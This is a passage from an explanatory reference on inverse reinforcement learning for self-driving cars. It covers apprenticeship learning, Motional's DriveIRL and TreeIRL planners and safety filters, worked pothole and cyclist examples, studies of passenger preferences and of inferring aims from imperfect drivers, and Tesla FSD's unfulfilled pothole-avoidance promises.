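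The algorithm starts with a list containing any one policy. In each round, it finds the weights, with overall size at most 1, that give the human the largest lead over the best policy on the list. It then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. It stops once the lead is at most a chosen tolerance ε.

When the algorithm stops, no weights of the permitted size let the human beat every policy on the list by more than ε. Some mix of those policies then has feature expectations within ε of the human's. For the true weights w*,

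|w*·μ(mix) − w*·μ(human)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(mix) − μ(human)‖ ≤ ε

The first step holds because a weighted sum of differences can't exceed the size of the weights times the size of the differences. The second uses the assumption that the true weights also have size at most 1.

A pothole example shows how much depends on the feature list. Suppose a driver passes 100 potholes, drives over 30 because a car is alongside, and shifts sideways to avoid the other 70. The learner's only features are strikes and shifts, so the driver's averages per pothole are (0.3, 0.7). The algorithm starts with a policy that always drives over the pothole, with averages (1, 0). The weights that score the driver furthest above this policy are about −0.71 on strikes and +0.71 on shifts. The best policy for those weights always shifts, with averages (0, 1). Mixing the two policies in the ratio 30 to 70 matches the driver's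 averages exactly, and the algorithm stops.

A car using this mix picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each trip. On 70% of trips it shifts at every pothole, including those with a car alongside, so on average it moves into another car at 21 of every 100 potholes. Its reward equals the driver's if only strikes and shifts matter, but the driver also cared about collisions. Abbeel and Ng prove that the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest part of the true reward that the features can't represent, so the guarantee is very weak when the collision feature is missing.

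They also suggest that engineers inspect the policies and choose one, which means inspecting at most one more policy than there are features. Here, neither policy would pass, because neither responds to the other car.

### Five driving styles, two minutes each

The simulated car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s (56 mph), faster than every other car. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, which was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The 15 features recorded which of these five positions the car was in and the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

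One researcher demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. For each style, the table shows the share of time spent in collision and the weight on collisions in the chosen policy's reward.

| Demonstrated style | Human | Learned policy | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
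| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Keep to the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The algorithm reproduced the collision-seeking style as readily as the careful ones, and the resulting car spent slightly more time in collision than the demonstrator did. The learned reward was aligned with the intent of the demonstrator, who meant to hit cars. IRL infers the objective behind the driving it is given, so someone has to make sure that objective is safe.

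The last row is a mild case of reward ambiguity. The driver was ignoring other cars, but the learned reward gives a small positive weight to hitting them. This weight hardly matters next to the +0.81 on the middle lane, but it might matter on a road where every position scored about the same.

Two minutes is very little data by the standard of Abbeel and Ng's theorem. For 15 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the theorem's bound is about 19,000 demonstrations. That many is always enough, but far fewer may be enough too. In a separate test on a grid with a known reward, the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions. The highway test had no known reward, so the evidence there is that the averages were similar and the researchers judged that the styles looked right.

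In 2008 Abbeel, Ng and two colleagues applied the approach to a real car in a parking lot. The system learned several driving styles from a few demonstrations, but nothing else in the lot was moving, and the reward was still a weighted sum of hand-designed features.

### How DriveIRL chooses a path

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes Motional's DriveIRL as the first learning-based planner to handle dense traffic using IRL. Many times a second, the planner generates candidate paths, removes those that fail a written safety check, scores the rest with a learned reward, and sends the best one to the car's controls.

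The hand-written generator computes candidate trajectories along the car's route, each with a constant acceleration between −5 m/s² (hard braking) and +1.5 m/s² (moderate acceleration). If the car has drifted from the centre of its lane, the candidates return it to the centre along curves of various radii. A typical scene yields 50 to 150 candidates, which differ mainly in speed.

The safety filter then checks whether the car could follow a candidate for one second, brake at 2.5 m/s² and still stay at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. It assumes every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². Suppose both cars are doing 15 m/s, the speed limit on the Strip, and the candidate keeps that speed. The car ahead stops in 32 metres. Motional's car covers 15 metres in the first second and about 50 more while braking, because the filter also limits how quickly braking can build up. The candidate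 therefore passes only if the gap is at least 65 − 32 + 1.5 ≈ 35 metres.

This check ensures that the car has a safe option at every step, as long as its assumptions hold. They fail if a vehicle ahead brakes harder than 3.5 m/s², although Motional's car can also brake harder than the filter assumes. The filter is more cautious than human drivers. A gap of 35 metres at that speed is 2.3 seconds, and in 6% of the recorded scenes the human driver came within 1.7 seconds of the vehicle ahead.

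The learned part is a neural network with about 88,700 parameters that computes a reward for each candidate path from six features: time to collision, the gap and relative speed to the vehicle ahead, the greatest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the greatest sideways acceleration, how smoothly the path continues the car's last second of motion, and how its speed compares with the limit. The maximum entropy formula converts each reward into the probability that an expert would choose that path, normalized over only the candidates in that scene.

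The dataset held 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the network on three-fifths of the scenes and kept the rest for validation and testing. They mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well, so they left out scenes in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane, which would also have excluded any large swerve around a pothole.

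### What the reward learned and what the filter added

The researchers replayed 3,000 recorded scenes with the planner in control of the car. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and did not react. The researchers compared the planner with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

| Planner | Hit a vehicle in front | Came within 1.5 m of it | Comfort score | Distance from the human's path |
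|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.815 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.830 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent driver model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.898 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.992 | 3.96 |

The learned reward most clearly helped the car drive more like the person. Without the filter, DriveIRL was only slightly safer than the written formula and less comfortable, but it stayed about twice as close to the human's path. The filter cut collisions from about nine to three and close approaches from about 51 to 18, but it made the ride slightly less comfortable and reduced the progress score from 0.986 to 0.971.

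Other tests changed one part of the training at a time, using 1,000 scenes. Removing time to collision from the features raised collisions from 0.1% to 5.5%, and removing the link to the last second of motion lowered the comfort score from 0.840 to 0.697. Randomly moving the car from its recorded starting position during training reduced close approaches from 5.5% to 1.5%. This trained the network to recover from small errors, which are also a problem for cloned policies.

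A human's exact path is almost never among the candidates, so training treats the nearest candidate as the preferred example. The researchers first exclude candidates that might be unsafe, and when they skipped this step, collisions rose to 3.6%. Some of the caution in the learned reward therefore came from a written rule for selecting examples, so comparing the car with and without the filter understates how much written rules contributed.

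### On the Strip

Phan-Minh and colleagues then tested the car on the Strip with a trained operator at the wheel. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. All other interventions were required by the test rules, such as at roadworks and bus stops. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles and needed only the required interventions. But even if the filter had made no difference, there would have been about a one in five chance of seeing no undesired behaviour in 6.9 miles.

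*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later Motional study, provides much better evidence. It tested a version of DriveIRL trained on 1,360 hours of driving, along with a new planner that replaces DriveIRL's candidate generator with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS tries out sequences of actions in a simple model of the road and explores the promising ones further. The counts below are calculated from the reported miles per event.

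| Result on Las Vegas roads | DriveIRL, no filter | DriveIRL, filter | MCTS alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Safety interventions | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| – for a vehicle ahead | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| – for a vehicle cutting in | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| – for a traffic light | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Reports of driving too slowly | 11 | 31 | 0 | 2 |
| Reports of jerky driving | 10 | 40 | 41 | 20 |

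With the filter, interventions for other vehicles fell from one every 1.7 miles to one every 29 miles. Interventions for traffic lights changed much less, from one every 8 miles to one every 13, and this difference could be due to chance because there were so few events. The filter checks for collisions and has no rule about red lights, so this pattern would be expected.

The filter also made the car slower and jerkier. Tomov and colleagues blame the fixed set of candidates. In any given scene, most candidates accelerate or brake too much, and removing the dangerous ones may leave no comfortable option. In 134 simulated scenes where a vehicle cut in sharply, the filter reduced the collision rate from 34% to 16% but also lowered the comfort score from 0.86 to 0.75.

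The MCTS generator builds candidates to suit the scene. Every half second over the next eight seconds, it can choose among five levels of jerk, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences. It finds 100 promising sequences in 400 rounds of search, which take about 10 milliseconds. A hand-written reward with terms for comfort, speed, collisions and following distance guides this search. The learned reward then picks the most human-like candidate.

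When MCTS ran on the road without the learned reward, jerky driving was almost five times as frequent per mile, and safety interventions were more than twice as frequent. The learned reward therefore seems to have mainly improved comfort, with some benefit to safety, after a written objective had already narrowed the choice.

Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as nearly 100 times safer than unfiltered DriveIRL. That matches the results for interventions involving a vehicle ahead, but the improvement across all safety interventions was about 12-fold. The two planners also used different software to smooth their paths. Safety drivers intervened when they judged a situation unsafe, but later simulations indicated that many of these interventions had not prevented a crash.

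### A detour that no one proposes

The traffic-light results show one gap in this design, since a filter blocks only the dangers it is written to detect. Potholes reveal a second gap, because DriveIRL's candidates all return to the centre of the lane and must either drive over a hole there or stop before it. TreeIRL has the same limitation because it plans only speed along the lane and leaves sideways movement to future work.

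We can compare the invented weights from the start of this reference, −10 for a strike and −1 for each second of delay, with a much heavier penalty for strikes.

| Candidate | Strikes | Delay | Score at −10 per strike | Score at −100 per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, stay in lane | 1 | 0 s | −10 | −100 |
| Slow down, stay in lane | 1 | 3 s | −13 | −103 |
| Stop short and wait for help | 0 | 60 s | −60 | −60 |
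| Shift half a metre | 0 | 0.5 s | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the generator offers only the first three candidates, the car drives over the hole at full speed. If an engineer responds by raising the penalty to 100, the car stops in the road. The original weights would have chosen the shift if the generator had offered it, so the problem is the missing candidate, even though both results look like faults in the reward.

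Missing candidates can also distort the learned reward. Suppose a recorded driver moved half a metre to the left to miss a pothole, too little for the researchers to exclude the scene. The nearest candidate stays in the lane and hits the pothole, and the only candidates that avoid it stop short. Training would then treat the scene as evidence that the driver chose to hit the pothole rather than stop. If the reward included a pothole feature, a careful driver's swerves could therefore lower the penalty for hitting potholes.

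Phan-Minh and colleagues compared their candidates with human driving. Over six seconds, the closest candidate was 0.31 from the human's path on their distance measure, while the one the network chose was 1.22 away. They concluded that the candidates were diverse enough. But the test scenes came from the same data, which had no lane changes or large deviations, so they could not have detected a shortage of sideways moves this way.

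The trade-off between hitting a pothole and steering around it belongs in the reward rather than the safety filter. The filter can only remove a path or keep it, so a rule against hitting potholes would forbid a light bump even when avoiding it meant driving too close to a cyclist. The filter would still need a new rule to check the space beside the car as well as the gap ahead, because the car could shift sideways.

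### Learned scores and written checks since DriveIRL

Planners that generate candidates and score them are now common in research. Some methods also use the scores to generate new candidates. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) start from a planner's own proposals, then repeatedly sample new paths near the ones that score best. Their method, TOAD, improved benchmark results for seven existing planners without retraining them. It could in principle find a detour that the planner had missed, if the score accounts for potholes. But searching harder can also lead to situations that a faulty reward scores too highly, as Tien and colleagues found in other tasks.

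Other researchers have focused on the scorer. *AlpaSafe* (2026) trains a separate score to choose among paths from an existing driving model, without changing the model. According to *DA-WAM* (2026), most scorers rely on the current scene and rarely predict what would happen after each candidate path, so two similar paths can get similar scores even if only one ends in a crash. It therefore gives the scorer a compact prediction of the future for each candidate. It also describes BeyondDrive, which creates dangerous paths that closely resemble an expert's. Recordings of good drivers lack such examples, a gap that the artificial collisions Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed for the golf cart would also have filled.

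A score can also be learned without IRL. The scorer in *CLOVER* (2026) learns to predict the marks that a set of written rules would give each path. Applying the rules requires the future positions of other vehicles, which aren't available on the road, so the network estimates the marks from camera images. Human preferences enter such a score only through the people who wrote the rules. If the rules don't cover potholes, more training on their marks won't lead the scorer to penalize paths that hit potholes.

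*Mosaic* (2026) combines candidate paths from rule-based and learned planners, and applies two layers of written checks. A verifier first rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A written score then covers a longer period and includes leaving the road and driving against traffic, which the verifier ignores. The score multiplies its safety terms, so a zero on any of them rules the path out. However, the collision term never falls below 0.5 for a stationary obstacle. If the system treated a pothole as one, that term would at most halve the score of a path straight through it, which amounts to a hand-set trade-off between damage and progress.

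Researchers also still use IRL over a list of candidates. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits its weights with nearly the same formula as DriveIRL, but requires every cost weight to be zero or more. In the pothole calculation, this requirement would have ruled out the solution that rewarded the car for moving sideways. In the study of off-road pits, a similar rule could have prevented a pit from being assigned a lower cost than flat road. The rule works only when the designers already know which features are undesirable.

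Hu and colleagues report that field systems often limit learning to higher-level decisions, such as which manoeuvre to make, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, uses a design close to DriveIRL's. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that Aurora's system proposes many behaviours and ranks them with a reward learned from expert driving, using maximum entropy IRL and LEARCH, the method behind Crusher's terrain costs. Engineers add written rules for events that experts seldom meet, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Where demonstrations are missing or uninformative, people label the better choice in virtual tests, which could include a pothole with a lorry alongside.

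Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer on board Waymo's cars that checks the paths their learned model generates. *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026) reports that Motional began a fully driverless commercial service on the Strip and in downtown Las Vegas in December 2026. The launch alone is not evidence for DriveIRL or TreeIRL, because Motional's commercial cars may use a different planner from those in its published research.

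## Whether people want a car to drive as they do

Motional fitted one reward to a whole group of expert drivers, but passengers differ in how much speed, space and comfort they want. A car could instead learn a separate reward from each owner. *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) uses IRL to learn individual styles so that a car can reproduce them. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) points out that such work assumes people want to be driven the way they drive, and tests that assumption by having people ride in a simulated car that copies their own driving.

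### Fifteen passengers and their own driving

The participants were 15 students who had been driving for about five and a half years on average. In the first session, each drove a 9.6-mile simulated course with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, each sat as a passenger while the simulator performed four tasks from the course in four styles: the participant's own recorded driving, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had created. After each task, participants rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

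The researchers didn't tell participants that one style was their own. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble. To compare styles, they gave each drive a defensiveness score based on measures such as following distance, braking distance and turning speed.

On average, people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). But only nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style on any task, and the difference was significant for only two of the four tasks: overtaking a slow car while another approached fast in the next lane, and turning left at traffic lights. When a car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. One participant, shown a copy of their own driving, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

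On each task, 80–93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46–67% misidentified their own style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, but the defensiveness of the believed style had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their actual style. Participants did have some idea of how they drove, since guessing among four styles would be wrong about 75% of the time. Part of the 0.86 correlation may come from people assuming they drove in the style they liked, since they gave both ratings in the same interview.

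The evidence is suggestive but limited. The statistical tests treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt hard braking, and none of the tasks involved a pothole.

Basu and colleagues connect their result with earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. If that is the explanation, the recorded driving showed a real preference, but one that people hold only when driving. People may instead drive more aggressively than they mean to. Either way, a car that inferred a driver's objective perfectly could still be wrong for the same person as a passenger. In a later dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu therefore sets out to learn the objective the passenger wants. The ratings in the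 experiment are one source of evidence about that objective that doesn't require a demonstration.

### What else a recording contains

How people drive depends on what they want, but also on what they believe and notice, and how skilled they are. In the pilot for Basu's study, one person recognised a copy of their own driving because it stopped too early at a junction, which they blamed on a tight brake. An IRL system would probably have treated the early stop as a preference for caution. Participants with a year or less of driving experience couldn't use the simulator properly, so their recordings would be even less reliable evidence of what they wanted.

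A driver's mistaken belief can distort the learned reward as much as the inattention in the worked example did. Suppose a driver considers hitting a pothole as bad as a ten-second delay, and comes to a puddle that would take three seconds to go around. The driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the water hides a pothole, which makes driving through only as bad as a one-second delay on average, so the driver goes through. In fact, 80% of such puddles hide a pothole. If the IRL system assumes the driver knows this, it will infer that the driver considers hitting a pothole less bad than a delay of 3/0.8 = 3.75 seconds. The car will then drive over a visible pothole to save four seconds, when the driver would have accepted a delay of up to ten seconds to avoid it.

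Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe how errors about a person's available actions, information or long-term plans can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person values. If the car's sensors miss a motorcycle to the left, a driver who couldn't move left will seem to have chosen to hit the pothole. People can also disagree about what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans ask whether a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked reveals anything about the pilot's values. The same question arises when a driver jerks the wheel at the sight of a pothole, and researchers can't settle it from the recording because it doesn't contain the driver's thoughts.

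Long-term plans are hard to infer from short recordings. In one example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. A driver may stay in a badly broken lane for a kilometre because it leads to their exit. Clips as short as Motional's 11-second scenes would mostly show the driver choosing the rough lane.

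People also act against their own aims in systematic ways. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed optimal choices plus random errors assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allowed for procrastination never did. The second model worked because the researchers had thought of procrastination beforehand.

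### Behaviour alone cannot separate aims from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a system could learn a person's aims and mistakes together without being told what mistakes to expect. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). Even if the observer knows that policy perfectly, every possible reward fits it, because some planner would always turn that reward into the observed behaviour.

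For someone who always steers around potholes, the possible explanations include these.

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|
| To avoid potholes | Chooses the best action |
| To hit potholes | Chooses the worst action for that aim |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits whatever the reward |
| To make exactly the movements they make | Takes the highest immediate reward |

Recordings from other roads can't show which of these explanations is right, because all four predict the same driving everywhere. The possible harm is also large, because for any policy a car adopts, the recordings can't rule out a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could incur.

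When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. With a little extra code, any such program can also generate the driver's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The "fixed habits" explanation is hardly longer than the policy program, since it is just the policy plus a reward of zero. A realistic account of someone's aims and biases contains more information, so it should be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the explanation that a driver wants to hit potholes but plans backwards is almost as simple as the explanation that the driver wants to avoid them and plans sensibly.

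These conclusions are only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would be an artificial choice.

The pothole calculation depended on the same kind of assumption. The clear-road data seemed to fix the weights at −4.89 for a strike and −2.94 for a unit of sideways shift, but only on the assumption that people choose higher-scoring options more often. If people chose lower-scoring options more often, weights of +4.89 and +2.94 would fit the same 180 passes exactly.

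### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Hardly anyone would believe that drivers are trying to hit potholes and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that this judgement, which they call a "normative assumption", doesn't come from the recordings. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share such assumptions and that designers could build some of them into a system.

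The assumptions needn't describe the driver's whole psychology. Rawat and Rust review what economists and machine-learning researchers need to know to recover a reward from behaviour. Assuming that people are more likely to choose better options isn't enough to identify the reward, because a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's observed probability always fits perfectly. That reward is similar to the last row in the table, since it favours whatever drivers usually do.

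More information can rule out such rewards. Researchers can calculate the full reward if they know how the driver expects the world to respond, how much the driver discounts the future, and the reward for one action in each situation. They can also determine the reward up to a constant by observing the driver in two environments that respond differently enough to the same actions. When researchers know the reward, they can infer beliefs instead. In one study, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win each service game, then used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

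A driver's response to visible potholes could also help reveal what the driver believes about puddles. If the driver accepts up to ten seconds of delay to avoid a certain pothole strike, but only one second to avoid a puddle, the ratio implies that the driver believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden hole. This assumes that the driver dislikes both strikes equally and weighs risks consistently.

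Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, jointly infer what someone understands and what they want. In their example, a woman prefers a bakery in a courtyard but goes to a fast-food restaurant because she doesn't know that she can reach the courtyard through an unlocked building. A system using standard IRL would infer that she prefers the restaurant. A driver who doesn't realise that cars can use a bus lane could similarly seem to prefer hitting a pothole to moving into that lane.

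The simulation used three small mazes in which some walkers didn't notice the shortcuts. One such walker reached her preferred goal in only one maze, because the other two required a shortcut. Standard IRL inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method identified the right one. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgements were closer to the joint method's than to standard IRL's. However, the joint method had to consider only one possible misunderstanding, and drivers can misunderstand a road in many ways.

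Researchers don't always need to recover the whole reward. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward that fits the demonstrations. Other predictions depend on the researchers' assumptions, so a car that drives well in the city where it learned its reward may drive badly on rural roads, where traffic behaves differently.

### Learning from several imperfect drivers

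A system that learns from many drivers could use the differences between them instead of averaging them out. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. They find all the rewards under which this would be true for each person, then keep only the rewards that fit everyone.

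Suppose each unit of sideways shift has a penalty of 1 and hitting a pothole has an unknown penalty s. One driver always hits potholes that a one-unit shift would avoid, and so incurs s − 1 more than necessary each time if s is more than 1. Another always shifts three units to avoid a pothole, and incurs 3 − s more than necessary if s is less than 3. If neither driver's excess is ever more than 1.5, the first driver's choices imply that s is at most 2.5, and the second's that it is at least 1.5. Together the drivers restrict s to a narrow range, even though neither acts optimally if s is 2.

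The result depends heavily on the stated limits. With a limit of 0.5 for both drivers, no value of s fits, which reveals a mistake. With 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second, only 1.5 fits, so the system would report a wrong value with no uncertainty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data.

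Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the highest possible score under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550. The method also did better in a test with a language model and arithmetic tools, but they didn't test it on driving.

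Their method assumes that everyone imperfectly pursues the same objective, but real drivers may want different things. In a TU Delft master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) mixes demonstrations from simulated drivers with three different aims. The egoistic driver cares only about its own progress, the altruistic one only about its effect on other vehicles, and the prosocial one about both equally. Standard IRL fits a single reward to the demonstrations from all three.

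Koev instead has the designer choose the balance as an angle, α:

target reward = cos α × own progress + sin α × effect on others

An angle of 0° is egoistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic. Training uses all the demonstrations, but a penalty pulls the learned reward towards the target. The table shows results from a simulated junction without traffic lights, where each car had 20 seconds to cross.

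| Target for the learned car | Collided | Crossed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Egoistic | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Prosocial | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Altruistic | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The angle clearly changed how the car drove. Koev considers the prosocial setting the most useful, but much of its safety advantage came from completing fewer crossings. It had about 50 collisions for every 100 successful crossings, compared with 53 for the egoistic setting. The demonstrators also drove poorly. The altruistic one never crossed, yet collided 29% of the time. The experiment shows that a designer can influence what a car learns from mixed driving, but provides little evidence that the car would drive safely.

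### When the passenger, the cyclist and the law disagree

Choosing the angle means deciding whose interests count. Suppose a car approaches a pothole with a cyclist just ahead and to one side. The car can squeeze between the cyclist and the pothole, wait behind the cyclist and then go around the pothole, or drive over it. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Passenger | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
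| Squeeze past both | −0.5 | −8 |
| Wait, then go round | −4 | −1 |
| Drive over the pothole | −10 | 0 |

With Koev's formula, the car squeezes past at any angle below about 27° and waits at angles between 27° and 81°. Above 81°, it drives over the pothole because having a car behind would cause the cyclist slight discomfort. Recordings could show the angle implied by the drivers' choices. If the drivers often squeezed past cyclists, the car would learn through IRL to do the same, without any input from the cyclists.

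Koev's experiments leave out cyclists because the social term counts only the car's effect on other vehicles. The thesis warns that a car that gives way to every other car might still obstruct a pedestrian, and that one number can't represent the interests of everyone on the road. Giving pedestrians and cyclists a separate term would help, but someone would have to choose its weight.

Participants in Basu's study often preferred a car that drove more cautiously than they did. This suggests that passengers and other road users may disagree less about how a car should drive than recorded driving implies. However, the participants judged the ride from inside the car, so their ratings are only indirect evidence of how they would balance their own convenience against a cyclist's safety.

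The law can settle some conflicts by ruling out an action. If it requires a minimum distance from cyclists, a safety filter can remove squeezing past the cyclist from the car's options, whatever the angle. The car still has to choose between waiting and hitting the pothole, and the law may not address that choice. Drivers also routinely break some rules, for instance by rolling through stop signs, so their driving is an unreliable guide to the law.

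Companies could have commercial reasons to favour the passenger. Koev expects that a delivery company might choose a more egoistic setting to save time, or that a manufacturer might sell one as a "sport" mode, while people outside the car bear much of the added risk. A regulator could require a minimum angle, but drivers might learn to take advantage of cars that always give way, and acceptable driving differs between countries. Koev calls the choice political and doesn't say who should make it, but argues that designers should state the angle openly so that regulators and the public can challenge a choice that would otherwise depend on whose driving happened to be in the training data.

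## Potholes, rolling stops and assertive driving in commercial cars

Tesla and Waymo have to decide how their cars should treat passengers, other road users and the law, and neither company publishes the objective its cars follow. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has driven into potholes for years, while Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised that it will avoid them. Despite its name, the version sold to owners needs a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over.

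### How Tesla trains FSD

Tesla discloses little about training beyond its software release notes. The notes for version 12, copied in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), describe a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Walter Isaacson writes in his 2023 biography of Musk that the clips came from customers' cars and that staff graded them so the network would copy the better drivers. This resembles behaviour cloning in which graders decide whose driving counts as good.

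Tesla later added reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards based on the results and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The notes for version 13, in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), list better "reward predictions" for avoiding collisions. According to the June 2026 notes for version 14.3.4, in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), Tesla improved the handling of small animals by training on harder examples and adding rewards for "better proactive safety".

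That wording suggests engineers choose at least some of the rewards. Tesla has not said that FSD uses IRL to infer a reward from human driving. FSD can still have the same kind of fault as a system that does, because copying human drivers also copies their bad habits, and a reward written by engineers can leave out potholes.

Tesla trained the October 2026 software for cars with its older computers using the newer cars' version 14 as a guide, according to Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*. If version 14 drives over potholes, the older cars may learn to do the same.

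### Seven years of promised pothole avoidance

In April 2019, Lambert (2019), a reporter at the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, drove more than 300 km in Quebec using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He had to take over only to avoid large potholes. Musk replied "Definitely" when asked whether Tesla would deal with the problem.

In February 2020, Electrek reported, Musk agreed that a new way of labelling road scenes in 3D could be used to build pothole maps. That August, he said that Tesla was labelling bumps and potholes so that cars could slow down or steer around them, according to *特斯拉FSD即将迎来重大升级* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Tesla North's *Tesla Autopilot FSD Will Soon Be Able to Steer Around Bumps* (2020) took his statement to mean that the feature would arrive soon.

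Tesla first listed pothole avoidance as an upcoming improvement in its release notes in early April 2026, according to *Tesla人工智能總監預告* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. The June notes still listed "Add pothole avoidance" as upcoming. On 30 August, Musk told a user who wanted the feature that it was "coming soon". The next day, Electrek's *Tesla FSD can soon avoid potholes, says Elon Musk* pointed out that he had promised it in 2019 and that FSD still couldn't do it.

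In early October, Phil Duan, a senior engineer on Tesla's AI team, said that improvements for broken road surfaces and navigation were on the way. He was replying to Farhan Thawar, an executive at the software company Shopify, who had praised the latest version but called these its two biggest annoyances.

Version 15 began to reach early-access users in November 2026. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla says the new version is better at spotting potholes and should avoid deep standing water. The article mentions no similar claim about steering around potholes. As of early December, there was no good public evidence that Tesla had delivered the reliable pothole avoidance Musk promised.

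### Why FSD might drive over a pothole

Electrek writes that FSD has mostly been unable to spot potholes, "or at least uninterested" in moving to avoid them. Better detection would fix only the first of these faults.

There is some evidence that FSD perceives the road surface poorly. IT之家 reports that it is fairly good at avoiding boxes, horse manure and fallen car parts, but still has trouble with potholes and sudden changes in road layout. 星島日報 reports that it also often fails to recognise large bumps.

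A pothole is harder to judge than a box on the road because most of it is out of sight. A camera 1.4 metres above a flat road and 30 metres from a hole half a metre wide can see only about the top 2 cm of the hole's far wall, so a shallow hole and a deep one may look much the same. At 50 km/h, the car covers those 30 metres in just over two seconds.

Motional's DriveIRL could not swerve around a pothole because none of its candidate paths left the centre of the lane. FSD can steer around boxes, so if it doesn't steer around a pothole, an inability to make small detours is probably not the reason.

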